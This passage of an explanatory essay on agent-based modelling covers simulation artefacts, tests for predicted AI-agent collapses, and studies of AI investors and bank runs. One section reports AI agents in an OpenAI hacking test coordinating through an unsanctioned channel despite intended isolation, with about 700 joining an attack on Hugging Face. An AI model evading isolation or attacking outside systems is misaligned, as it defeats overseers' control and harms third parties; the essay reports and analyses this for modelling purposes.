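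They also cite the view that a model can make useful predictions long before anyone knows its parameters well, because its output depends on only a few stiff directions. This is true only if the prediction depends on the same directions as the data. In the server model, raising *m* while lowering *p* to keep *pm* constant doesn't change the recorded loads, so this direction is perfectly sloppy. But the same change turns model B into model A, and so turns a harmless data feed into one that overloads a server at every step.

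## When is a predicted failure an artefact of the assumed rules?

A modeller can also attribute a predicted failure to one assumption when another assumption in the same model produces it. Modellers have found several such mistakes by rebuilding well-known simulations and changing details that had seemed unimportant.

### Errors and artefacts

Galán and colleagues define an "error" as a mismatch between what a program does and what its author intended, which verification can reveal. For example, a loop might skip some agents when it was meant to update all of them. Nobody can tell from the code alone whether it contains an error, because that depends on what the author intended.

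Some errors come from the computer's arithmetic. Most programs store decimal numbers with tiny rounding errors, so 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 gives about −6 × 10<sup>−17</sup> instead of zero. Suppose a simulation bankrupts any trading agent whose balance falls below zero. An agent that starts with 60 cents and spends 40 and then 20 would go bankrupt, although it had exactly enough money. If many agents spend their last cent, the rounding could produce what looks like a wave of failures.

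An artefact can occur even if the program does exactly what its author intended. Galán and colleagues call an assumption core if the author considers it important to the model's purpose. Accessory assumptions, such as the shape of a grid or the choice of random-number generator, are included only because the program needs them to run. An artefact is a significant result caused by an accessory assumption that the author wrongly thinks makes no difference. For example, a pattern might appear on a grid of squares but not on one of hexagons.

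The same assumption can be core to one claim and accessory to another. In the two-server example, simultaneous updating is core to the claim that agents polling a feed on the hour will overload a server, but accessory to the claim that any agents who prefer the emptier server will overload one. Biologists also have to choose between update rules. *Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games* uses simultaneous updates for populations with non-overlapping generations and random, one-at-a-time updates for those with overlapping generations.

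### Cooperation that needed a common clock

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated players on a square grid who either cooperated or defected in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, an individual always scores more by defecting, but everyone scores more if all cooperate than if all defect. Each player played against its neighbours and itself, then copied the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Cooperators and defectors both survived indefinitely in shifting patterns, and other researchers took this as evidence that living in a fixed territory favours cooperation.

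All the players in Nowak and May's simulation update at the same moment. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that social systems seldom have a global clock. They repeated the simulation on a 99-by-99 grid, starting with one defector in the centre. With simultaneous updates, they reproduced Nowak and May's pattern. When they let at most one player update at a time, keeping the average time between a player's updates the same, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations.

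A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a cooperator earns 1 from each cooperator it meets, a defector earns 1.9, and neither earns anything from defectors. Along a straight border between the two groups, each defector meets three cooperators and scores 5.7, while each cooperator meets six, including itself, and scores 6. If everyone updates at once, the whole front row of defectors switches to cooperation, and the border stays straight. If only one defector switches, the defectors on either side of it now meet four cooperators and score 7.6, while the best cooperators nearby score 7. The new cooperator therefore soon switches back.

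The collapse of cooperation also depends on the payoffs. If defecting earns 1.5 from each cooperator instead of 1.9, the defectors beside the new cooperator score only 6 against a neighbouring cooperator's 7, so they switch too. Cooperators can then advance along a straight border even when players update one at a time. Huberman and Glance showed that Nowak and May's result depended on all players updating at once, but they did not show that cooperation always fails otherwise.

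Simultaneous updating does not always help cooperation. According to EvoLudo's tutorial *Cooperation in structured populations*, the effect reverses in the snowdrift game, where a player does best by cooperating if its partner defects. When players in that game cooperate with some probability, placing them on a grid promotes cooperation only if they update asynchronously.

Huberman and Glance also tested whether delayed information could justify simultaneous updating. When players updated one at a time but compared old scores, more cooperation survived with longer delays.

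### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993) simulated a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can announce prices at any time and trade as soon as a bid meets an offer. Their "zero-intelligence" traders named random prices and learned nothing. Some could name any price, while others faced what Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint, which stopped buyers from bidding more than the goods were worth to them and sellers from asking for less than their costs. The constrained traders achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder concluded that an auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, not from the traders' intelligence or motives. They also claimed that prices converged towards the theoretical equilibrium, where supply equals demand.

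In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that the average price could be far from equilibrium when supply and demand were not symmetric. They called Gode and Sunder's results artefacts of the experimental set-up. In his 2008 lecture *Market-Based Systems*, Cliff used simple probabilities to explain the problem. He had used them to predict where the random traders would fail before he tested the traders in simulations.

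For example, suppose every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer values the item at 150, and the auction allows prices from 0 to 200. Buyers bid at random between 0 and 150, and sellers ask for a random price between 50 and 200. To keep the calculation simple, the auction draws one buyer and one seller at a time. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint between the two. The average price is then 100, however many buyers and sellers there are.

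| Sellers | Buyers | Equilibrium price | Average price with random traders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | Anywhere from 50 to 150 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 150 | 100 |

A modeller who ran only the first case would think the traders had found the middle of the equilibrium range. In the second case, five sellers cannot find a buyer. Competition should therefore push the price down to 50, but random sellers do not react to being left out.

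Cliff and Bruten therefore gave the traders a simple way to learn. Each trader has a profit margin, which it raises or lowers after seeing other traders' prices. A seller with a cost of 50 and a margin of 40% asks for 70. If it sees someone else sell at 60, it might move 30% of the way towards that price and ask for 67. Sellers who fail to trade keep cutting their margins, which brings the price down towards 50. These traders behaved significantly more like people in market experiments.

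Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute both of Gode and Sunder's main claims. They found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people, so the random traders' prices barely converged even in the original kind of market. A model with simple learning came close to the human figure, at 1.74.

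They also dispute the cause of the efficiency. Gode and Sunder's rule stops buyers from bidding more than the item is worth to them. A market can reasonably stop buyers from bidding more money than they have, but its organisers cannot know what the item is worth to each buyer. The rule therefore describes how traders behave, because it makes them refuse any trade that would leave them worse off.

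The effect of this rule follows from a chain of inequalities. When two traders agree a deal,

seller's cost ≤ offer ≤ bid ≤ buyer's value,

so no trade can destroy value. Without the rule, a seller with a cost of 120 might sell to a buyer who values the item at 80, which wastes 40. Gode and Sunder knew that the constraint mattered, and their program applied it correctly. Their mistake was to credit it to the market instead of the traders.

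The market's rules may still matter. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* also drops the assumption that traders can keep drawing new random prices. Without it, refusing bad trades was no longer enough to make the auction efficient, and the result depended on the type of market. Learning sharply increased efficiency, whereas in the original version it had slightly reduced efficiency.

### Axelrod's norms

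In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a simulation to study how a group can maintain a norm when punishing offenders hurts the punisher. Each of 20 agents has a boldness, which determines how readily it defects, and a vengefulness, which is the probability that it punishes a defector it has seen. When an agent defects, it gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. An agent that punishes a defector loses 2 points, and the defector loses 9. After every four rounds, agents with high scores have more offspring, and small random mutations change some of the offspring's traits.

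Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations each. The runs ended in three different ways, but he correctly concluded that the norm would usually collapse. He then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone they see failing to punish a defector. The norm held in all five runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defections if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

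Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both versions and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations, the metanorm had almost always worked, as Axelrod reported, but over the longer period the norm usually collapsed. They also proved that the starting conditions make no difference in the long run, because mutations can eventually take the population from any state to any other. *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out that without mutations the population could get stuck in different states depending on where it started.

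The norm collapses because it works too well. Suppose all agents are fully vengeful, and each has a probability *S* of seeing a particular defection. Compared with another agent, the defector gains 3 points plus the 1 point that the other loses. It expects to lose 19 × 9 × *S* = 171*S* points in punishments, while the other agent expects to pay 2*S* to punish it. Defecting therefore gives an advantage only if

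4 − 169*S* > 0, or *S* < 4/169 ≈ 0.024.

Evolution favours agents that defect only when witnesses are this unlikely, so defections become very rare. Vengefulness then has almost no effect on an agent's score and can drift downwards by chance. The few remaining defections are also hard to see. If *S* is 0.01, an agent that doesn't punish a defector expects to lose only 18 × 0.01 × 9 = 1.6 points, less than the 2 points it would lose by punishing. Once enough agents stop punishing, bold agents take over.

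Galán and Izquierdo also changed several details that Axelrod had not treated as important.

| Change to the metanorm version | What happened to the norm |
| --- | --- |
| Mutation rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | It collapsed much sooner and recovered less often |
| One-tenth of the penalty for not punishing, and of the cost of imposing it | It collapsed quickly and permanently |
| Parents chose by repeatedly taking the better of two random agents | It collapsed quickly and almost permanently |
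| Gain from defecting of 10 instead of 3 | It held in almost all runs |

The last result is surprising but fits the explanation. With a larger gain, agents defect more often and more visibly, so those who fail to punish are more likely to get caught. Mutation has a similar effect, since a rate of 0.01 gives the population about one mutation per generation, which produces enough bold agents to keep punishment worthwhile.

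Galán and Izquierdo do not present their work as a criticism of Axelrod, who could not have run so many simulations in 1986. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supports his results. The two studies need not conflict, since Galán and Izquierdo also confirmed his short-run results.

Whether the long run matters depends on how long a round lasts. If the rounds are weekly meetings, a million generations take about 77,000 years, and the collapse is too distant to worry about. If software agents complete a round every second, the same number of generations takes 46 days. *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) studied long-run collapse for this kind of use, in computer systems with no central authority.

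### Testing a simulated collapse

These cases suggest five tests for a predicted failure of AI agents. A made-up supply chain illustrates these tests. One hundred AI purchasing agents each need 10 parts a day from a supplier that normally ships 1,000 a day and divides them equally. Each agent orders the 10 parts it needs plus twice the previous day's shortfall. One day, the supplier ships only 900 parts.

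| Day | Parts ordered per agent | Parts received | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 522 | 10 | 512 |

By day 10 the supplier can fill only 2% of orders. Suppose the modeller concludes that supply chains collapse when all the purchasing agents run on the same AI model.

The first check is to have someone else rebuild the simulation from its written description, without looking at the code. This often exposes gaps in the description. For example, "shortfall" could mean parts ordered minus parts received, as in the table, or parts needed minus parts received. Under the second meaning, the agents have no shortfall on day 2, so they order 10 parts again on day 3 and nothing collapses. Similarly, Axelrod's paper did not explain how he kept the population at exactly 20, so Galán and Izquierdo had to choose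 a method. If a rebuilt model gives a different result, either program may contain an error, or the description may allow both versions.

The next test is to change the updating order and the time step. In the original simulation, every agent receives all the parts it needs from day 2 onwards, so only the order book collapses. If the supplier instead fills orders one at a time until it runs out, agents at the back of the queue get nothing, and the failure does real harm. If agents order hourly instead of daily, and the supplier's hourly shipments match their hourly needs, orders reach 522 parts within ten hours.

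The modeller can then replace the behaviour rule with another that is equally plausible. If agents added the shortfall once instead of doubling it, orders would stay slightly too high but never grow. More generally, each day's shortfall equals the previous one times the multiplier, so it grows only if the multiplier is above 1. An agent that orders its average use over the past week would not react to the shortfall at all. The replacement needs some evidence behind it, such as logs of real orders, because a modeller can always find some rule that prevents the collapse. In the pricing simulations, changing which profit estimates the algorithms updated was enough to bring prices down to the competitive level.

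The fourth test is to add agents that can leave, adapt or be stopped. Some might switch to another supplier, and the supplier might reject orders above 20 parts. Agents that learn would respond differently to the two ways of sharing parts. If the supplier divides parts equally, an agent gains nothing by ordering 522, so it has no reason to continue. If the supplier serves a queue, a large order can benefit an agent near the front, and learning may make the shortage worse. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman ran a similar test on simple random traders, using reinforcement learning to search for better strategies. They found profitable ones, so traders who can adapt would not keep to the original rules.

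Finally, the modeller can remove the supposed cause and see whether the collapse remains. The modeller blamed the shared AI model, so the test is to give every agent a different multiplier between 1.5 and 2.5. Orders still grow without limit, because every multiplier is above 1. The shared model is therefore not necessary for the collapse, although it could matter in reality if it gave all the agents a high multiplier. Setting the multipliers below 1 does prevent the collapse, even if the agents are identical.

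Even if a predicted collapse passes all five tests, it may depend on an assumption nobody thought to change. A collapse may also fail a test and still be possible under narrower conditions. For example, if it disappears when agents act one at a time, the modeller can limit the claim to agents that act simultaneously and look for evidence that real agents do.

### Is every result an artefact?

A simulation result is an artefact only if the model's author is wrong about which assumption is responsible for it. Depending on assumptions is not enough, because every result follows from the program's rules and inputs. As Galán and colleagues put it, an artefact stops being one as soon as somebody discovers it.

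Identifying the assumption that causes a predicted failure does not show that the assumption holds in the real world. If the supply-chain modeller correctly traces the failure to the multiplier but has never measured one, the result shows only that the failure is possible. Order logs showing that real agents order twice their shortfall would make the result a reason for concern.

The same assumption can be well supported in one study and not in another. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, also modelled traders who place orders at random. They derived laws from the model linking the rate at which orders arrive to statistical properties of the market, then tested them on London Stock Exchange data. Real traders do not act at random, but the comparison can show whether this matters for those properties. Gode and Sunder's broader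 claim, that efficiency does not depend on traders' motives, needed evidence that the market itself imposed the crucial constraint, but the market did not impose it.

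## How closely do assumed rules match the behaviour of real AI agents?

The simulated supply chain collapsed because each purchasing agent ordered twice its shortfall. A modeller could check whether deployed agents do this by running one and watching what it orders. Being able to run such checks is the main reason to think that AI agents are easier to model than people.

### Running the agent itself

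Repeated trials on copies of an agent are useful beyond calibration, because a modeller can put a copy in any situation and record what it does. Hadfield and Koh point out that the stakes in such experiments can match those of real use. The modeller can give an AI agent the same task it would have in real use, whereas a human volunteer in a laboratory plays for a few dollars.

The modeller can also let the agent make the decisions inside the simulation instead of using a rule, but the cost of calling a language model limits this. Meng and Chen's market has 500 institutional investors and 5,040 periods, so one run would take about 2.5 million calls. A cheaper method is to question the agent in a few thousand situations, fit a simple rule to its answers, and check the rule on situations left out of the fit. The simulation still uses a rule, but the modeller knows how often the rule and the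 agent disagree.

Rules measured on people may be a poor substitute for rules measured on AI agents. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), a study based on experimental finance, concludes that LLM agents do not reproduce the behaviour of human traders.

### Why the measurements may not last

Measurements of an AI agent's behaviour can go out of date within months, when its developer releases a new version. They may also fail to describe the agent as deployed, because companies add instructions and filters that outsiders usually can't see.

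A new policy can also make old measurements unreliable. This is the Lucas critique: the relationships economists find in past data depend partly on what people expect, and a new policy changes their expectations. For example, a bank's records might show that 5% of depositors withdraw their money each month. If the bank announces that, from next month, withdrawals will take 90 days, many depositors will rush to withdraw before then, and the 5% figure will no longer predict withdrawals. Lucas proposed modelling what people want and know, then working out what they would do under each policy.

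The critique applies differently to different kinds of AI agent. A hand-written rule that ignores the waiting period stays the same until somebody rewrites it. A Q-learning agent has to experience the new policy before its estimates change, while a language model that reads the announcement can react immediately.

### One decision to withdraw money

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, gave Q-learning agents and language models the same financial decision. Fifty investors each own a share in a fund, and 30 of them can redeem it early for 1 unit of money. To pay out 1 unit, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, which hurts the investors who stay. They each receive

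2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*),

where *W* is the number of investors who redeem and *θ*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. At *θ* = 0.6, the best choice depends on the others.

| Other investors who redeem | Payoff from staying | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.20 | Stay |
| 10 | 1.13 | Stay |
| 20 | 1.00 | Either |
| 29 | 0.79 | Redeem |

If *θ* is below 0.5, an investor earns more by redeeming, whatever the other 29 do. If *θ* is 0.77 or higher, an investor earns more by staying, even if all the others redeem. Between these values there are two equilibria, one in which everyone stays and one in which everyone redeems, and investors earn more when everyone stays.

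The Q-learning investors were not given the formula. They observed *θ*, chose an action, and moved their estimate for that action 10% of the way towards the payoff they received. Each of 25 training runs lasted 500,000 episodes. The language-model investors were copies of R1-0528, a later version of R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Each copy was given a description of the fund, including the formula, and made one decision.

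| Version of the experiment | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *θ* known, no risk of default | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | All redeem below 0.5, all stay above 0.77, and they split in between |
| *θ* known, the fund may default | Redeem even when *θ* is well above 0.77 | Almost the same as without default |
| Each investor sees a noisy estimate of *θ*, no default | Redeem too often if the estimates are imprecise | Close to the theoretical prediction |

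### Why the Q-learners left too early

In the version with default, the fund earns its full return with probability *θ* and otherwise pays nothing to those who stayed. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about the average should not change its behaviour.

Suppose *θ* = 0.8 and everyone stays. Each investor earns 2 in 80% of episodes and nothing in the rest, which averages 1.6, while redeeming earns 1. Every default lowers an investor's estimate of the payoff from staying by 10%. Five defaults in a row take the estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, and the investor starts to redeem. The chance of five in a row is about one in 3,000, but there are hundreds of thousands of episodes. Everyone who stayed also loses in the same default, so their estimates fall together.

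Once the investors redeem, they no longer learn what staying would have paid. Only a random choice can correct the mistake, and by the end of training they make one in just 0.7% of episodes. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

Several changes to the experiment support this explanation. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing and the average return was unchanged, the investors stopped redeeming in cases where staying was always better. Slower learning only delayed the problem. At *θ* = 0.8, the investors first learned to stay and later drifted back to redeeming, and the slowest learners were still staying when the simulation ended. As with Axelrod's norms, a shorter simulation could have led to a different conclusion.

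The bias also depends on how the algorithm weights past payoffs. An investor that used their plain average would barely react to five defaults after a thousand episodes of staying, because its estimate would fall only from 1.60 to 1.59. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that constant experimentation would also make the estimates more accurate, but consider it unrealistic because training is expensive. An agent can make this mistake without other investors, so a firm could probably discover it by testing one agent alone. Other investors make it worse, because each one that redeems lowers the payoff from staying.

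*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the Q-learning investors' behaviour with simulated collusion. The investors coordinated on a choice that left all of them worse off, while the pricing algorithms in the collusion simulations coordinated on high prices that benefited them.

### Identical copies that disagreed

When *θ* was between 0.5 and 0.77, some copies of R1 redeemed and others stayed, although all had read the same text. The researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero, but tiny numerical differences between calls still led the copies to reason differently.

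Another language model sorted the written reasoning by what each copy expected of the others. Copies that expected the others to stay also stayed. Those that treated the others' choices as a coin toss, or prepared for the worst, redeemed. This is informative if the written reasoning reflects how the model made its decision, but the experiment does not establish that it does.

Identical copies of an agent can choose different actions, so copying an agent doesn't give a modeller a fixed rule. The modeller has to question many copies and estimate how often they choose each action. Giving every simulated agent the most common answer would make a split population unanimous, and could create a run that real copies would not produce.

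The copies agreed far more when each received a slightly different estimate of *θ*. All of them then reasoned that investors would redeem if their own estimate fell below some threshold, as theory predicts. But the prompt closely resembled a standard problem in economics called a global game, and some copies explicitly recognised it. Anand and colleagues expect more disagreement if investors are not told how the estimates work, but did not test this.

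Wording also affected the choices. When the researchers removed all references to funds and investors and called the options A and B, fewer copies chose the equivalent of redeeming, although the payoffs were the same. They suspect that financial language makes the model more cautious. Using a version of the story written in everyday language, with dollar amounts, had no significant effect.

### A new form of model risk

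Banks use "model risk" to mean the danger of losing money because a model is wrong or misused. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Sophia Kazinnik, a co-author of the study, calls its result "a new form of model risk". The investors faced the same fund with the same payoffs, and changing only the type of AI changed the outcome. A regulator with perfect data on a fund's assets could therefore still misjudge the danger of a run if it assumed the wrong kind of investor. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators collect data on the types of AI that investors use and how developers trained them.

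Agent-based modellers already knew that results depend on the behaviour rule, as the pricing simulations showed. The new development for regulators is that the rule is now a product, so a software update might replace it for thousands of investors on the same day.

Knowing the type of AI may not be enough, however. Kazinnik describes language models as the safer choice for financial stability, but Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, found frequent bank runs among them. Their simulation has 15 depositors and lasts 12 rounds, and the bank survives if the depositors leave their money in it. They ran five episodes with each of seven models, and the bank failed in 77% of episodes. It failed every time with four of the models, which implies that it survived about eight of the 15 episodes with the other three. A rule fitted to one language model may therefore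 be badly wrong for another, or for the same developer's next release.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. Fu and colleagues chose a bank whose survival depended on its depositors, whereas R1's investors never redeemed when the fund was strong. The depositors also had 12 chances to withdraw instead of one.

The way the program turned answers into actions may also have contributed. Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the program used that probability to draw the action at random. A depositor who reports 5% in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds, so about seven of 15 such depositors would withdraw, even though each strongly preferred to stay every time. The resulting withdrawals could be an artefact in the sense discussed earlier. The researchers could test for this by having the program always carry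 out the more likely action.

### When the rules of the bank change

Fu and colleagues' results also illustrate the Lucas critique. In one version, depositors could form a coalition whose members promised to leave their money in the bank and could withdraw only after giving notice. The failure rate fell from 77% to 26%, and the withdrawal rate from 54% to 18%. Part of this fall was automatic, since members could not withdraw immediately, but they had joined voluntarily. A rule fitted to the original version could not have predicted how many would join, because that version did not let depositors form a coalition.

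The effect of such a change also depends on the setting. In a similar simulation with a company's lenders, unpaid agreements proposed by the company worked better than coalitions of lenders. Some changes that helped one language model had no effect on another or worsened its results. A modeller would therefore have to test each combination of policy, setting and AI model, and repeat the tests after updates. Kazinnik expects Q-learning agents and language models to respond differently to new redemption rules, such as charging investors more to leave when many others are leaving, but her team has not yet tested this.

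### Do theorems about markets still apply?

Hadfield and Koh doubt that general results about rational buyers and sellers, which a modeller might rely on when AI agents are hard to measure, automatically apply to those agents. The best known of these results are the welfare theorems, the first of which gives conditions under which a competitive market reaches an outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Their reason for doubt is that an AI agent that shops for someone may not pursue what its owner wants. Nobody can list all their preferences in advance, and training can leave an agent with goals its developer did not intend.

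The owner may then get the wrong goods. Prices may also stop reflecting what people want, unless each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents each misjudge a product's value, typically by $10. If their errors are independent, the average error is typically about 32 cents. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average error is typically about $7, and adding more agents barely reduces it. Copies of one AI model could easily share errors.

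Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which such mistakes lower prices enough that consumers benefit overall.

AI agents might also have options that people lack. Two programs that can read each other's code could both cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because each sees that the other will cooperate only with a program like itself. Theorems and simulations that assume players can't inspect each other don't cover such programs.

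### Actions nobody listed

A case from July 2026 shows how hard it is to list in advance every option open to agents. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, each meant to be isolated from the others. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that the agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned channel (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

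A rule-based model built from the test's design would have had 1,200 unconnected agents, each perhaps able to try a solution, submit an answer or give up. No parameter values could have produced coordination, so even a thorough sensitivity analysis would have missed it.

To show what happened, the model would have needed an environment that could carry messages without being designed to, and agents that could leave and look for messages there. It would also have needed rules for whom the agents believed and whose instructions they followed. Simon (2026) reports in *The Crowd in the Machine* that a mistaken idea about how OpenAI would grade the test spread among the agents, and that one agent came to direct hundreds of others. Some agents refused to join. A modeller who had thought of all this would already have foreseen the failure, and would have needed the simulation only to estimate its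 size.

A cruder model could still have been useful as a warning. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of opening a channel that all the others can use. In a test with ten agents, the chance that at least one does so is 1%. With 1,200 agents, it is 1 − 0.999<sup>1200</sup>, or 70%. This assumes that agents act independently, which is doubtful for copies with similar instructions. Simon reports that several agents separately came up with the same method, which may reflect their shared training.

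Simon compares the agents to people in disasters, who use whatever means of communication still works when the usual ones fail. This suggests that modellers should generally assume agents will find a way to communicate if it helps with their task. The evidence is limited, because Simon's only other case also involved OpenAI agents, and the investigators of the July attack warned that their automated analysis might overstate how much the agents coordinated. Modellers can still use this assumption to simulate a worst case without knowing which channel the agents would use.

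A simulation that uses real AI agents still needs a list of the actions they can take. The copies of R1 could only redeem or stay, and the depositors in the original bank simulation could not contact one another. OpenAI's test revealed the unexpected behaviour because its software environment allowed more than its designers had intended. Researchers who want to discover unexpected actions need an environment that allows a similarly wide range of actions, but such an environment is harder to isolate from the outside world.

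## What does a model show if it cannot forecast?

A model that cannot forecast can still be useful. Schelling's segregation model did not predict which neighborhoods would segregate, and its households live on a grid unlike any real town. But it undermined the common belief that sharp segregation requires strong prejudice, by showing that mild preferences about neighbors can produce it. Like most simulations in which a population of AI agents collapses, it is a possibility proof, which shows that an outcome can arise from a given set of assumptions.

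### What follows from a run

In Schelling's model, households move if too few of their neighbours share their colour. Sugden's *Credible Worlds* (2000) repeated the exercise on a computer and confirmed that the two colours separate sharply. Schelling claimed only that such an exercise could discredit a few ideas that seem to "stand to reason" and show that "certain mechanisms could work".

The model is a counterexample to one such idea, that sharp segregation must come from deliberate policy or a strong dislike of the other group. A run shows that the model's assumptions together (*A*) are enough to produce segregation (*T*).

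It does not show that *A* is necessary, because a city could also segregate if banks refused to lend to one group. Nor does it show that *A* is true, since real households may not follow the rule or may be unable to afford a move. It does not give the probability of *T* either, which is

*P*(*T*) = *P*(*T* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*T* | not *A*) [1 − *P*(*A*)].

Suppose a simulated market of AI agents collapses in 900 of 1,000 runs with different random seeds. This puts *P*(*T* | *A*), the probability of collapse if the model's assumptions are true, at about 0.9. The simulation doesn't provide the probability that the assumptions are true or the probability of collapse if they are false. If the assumptions have a 1% chance of being true, the overall probability of collapse could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%, depending on how likely collapse is when they are false.

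A counterexample also covers only the assumptions the modeller tried. Sugden goes too far in claiming that segregation develops unless people are completely indifferent to their neighbours' colour. Suppose each household wants at least one of its eight neighbours to share its colour. In a large, random mixture of two equal groups, only (1/2)<sup>8</sup>, or 0.4%, of households are discontented at the start, so hardly anyone moves and the town stays mixed. If households want at least three similar neighbours, 14% start out discontented, and their moves can make others discontented too.

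### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Joshua Epstein's motto for agent-based modelling is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." This makes growing a pattern in a simulation necessary for explaining it, but not sufficient. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, stress that a simulation can produce a pattern by a process that has nothing to do with its real causes. Their example, borrowed from the philosopher Carl Craver, is that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way.

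Whether we must grow a pattern to explain it depends on what counts as growing it. The formula for the two servers explains why one of them overloads without anyone having to run a simulation. Epstein could reply that the formula also starts from what each agent does, but then a few lines of algebra would count as growing the pattern.

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested whether behaviour rules produce patterns in the way researchers expect. They added a one-sentence rule to the profile of every language-model agent in a simulation, then compared the result with the same simulation without the rule. Of 23 rules, 12 had a clear effect in the predicted direction.

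One simulation modeled cooperation that spreads as people copy generous partners. Some rules changed contributions in the first period, before agents had seen their partners' choices, so copying could not have caused that change. Someone who looked only at total contributions might have credited the wrong mechanism. Liu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to screen explanations before testing them on people or real data.

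### What can an imaginary city teach?

Sugden thinks models like Schelling's can do more than provide counterexamples. He also discusses George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, in which only sellers know how good their cars are. Every car is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner, so all the cars should change hands. But at a price of $4,000, only owners who value their cars at $4,000 or less will sell. If owners' values are spread evenly from zero up, the cars on offer are worth $2,000 on average to their owners and $3,000 to buyers, so nobody pays $4,000. The same happens at any other price, so no cars are sold.

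People do sell used cars, so economists cannot be learning the model's literal result. They take from it the more general idea that trade suffers when sellers know more than buyers. That idea does not follow logically from the model, and Sugden argues that only induction can justify the step. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect to find it in Cleveland. Schelling's model describes an imaginary city, which can support the same kind of inference if that city is credible.

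A credible model is like a realistic novel, whose characters are invented but behave consistently and in line with what we know about people. Sugden's best argument for this view is that the usual alternatives fail. Removing things from a real city such as Norwich would never produce the chequerboard used to model segregation, which counts against some philosophers' view that a model isolates one cause by removing the others. Testing whether segregation still appears when hexagons replace the squares only compares one imaginary city with another.

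The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff also uses the idea of credibility, but he criticises drawing conclusions about real cities from a credible model. According to Sjölin Wirling's *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* (2021), he thinks Schelling's model was important partly because it contradicted the hypothesis that segregation necessarily results from racist preferences. We can therefore learn what is possible from a minimal model, one too simple to resemble any particular place.

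Sjölin Wirling doubts that a model's credibility is enough to show that what it describes is possible. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, police arrest future criminals with the help of people who can foresee crimes. The story is coherent, but what it describes may be impossible. Judging whether a model describes something possible requires background knowledge, and she argues that philosophers have not yet specified what knowledge that is.

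She also distinguishes between kinds of possibility. Showing that faster-than-light travel involves no contradiction does not refute the claim that the laws of physics forbid it. Similarly, a model that shows only that segregation without racism is logically possible does not refute the claim that it could not happen in an actual city.

A how-possibly explanation is what philosophers call an account of how something could have happened. It can be useful before anyone knows whether it is true, because it gives investigators another cause to look for. Robert Brandon argued that evidence gradually turns such an explanation into an account of what actually happened. Alisa Bokulich added that each confirmed mechanism raises new questions. For example, if surveys confirmed that households move when neighbours like them are scarce, researchers would still need to find out whether those households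 fear isolation or falling house prices.

### Thirty years of prisoner's dilemmas

The philosopher Eckhart Arnold has made the harshest criticism of this kind of modelling. Axelrod had suggested that advice to players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma might also help national leaders in an arms race. Zhao and colleagues report Arnold's reply that more than thirty years of simulating the game had produced practically no successful empirical application, and that modellers had largely ignored this failure. Robert Northcott and Anna Alexandrova reached a similar conclusion about the prisoner's dilemma in general, even though more than 16,000 articles about it have been published since 1960.

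Arnold also objects to two common defences. Some modellers say their model is merely exploratory but don't say what it is supposed to find. Others say that every model simplifies. He accepts this second defence only if researchers can distinguish the causes in the model from everything else at work in the real system, because otherwise nobody can test the simplification.

The criticism does not affect Schelling's counterexample, which can refute a claim about what must be true without any further application. But one counterexample is enough to do this, so decades of similar simulations need another justification. Research on AI agents could become just as repetitive if modellers keep publishing new simulated collapses without measuring how deployed agents behave.

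### Seven purposes

Some of these disputes arise because people judge a model by the standards of a purpose it was not built for. Researchers build agent-based models for at least seven purposes, and each purpose requires different support.

| Purpose | What the modeller has to provide | Example |
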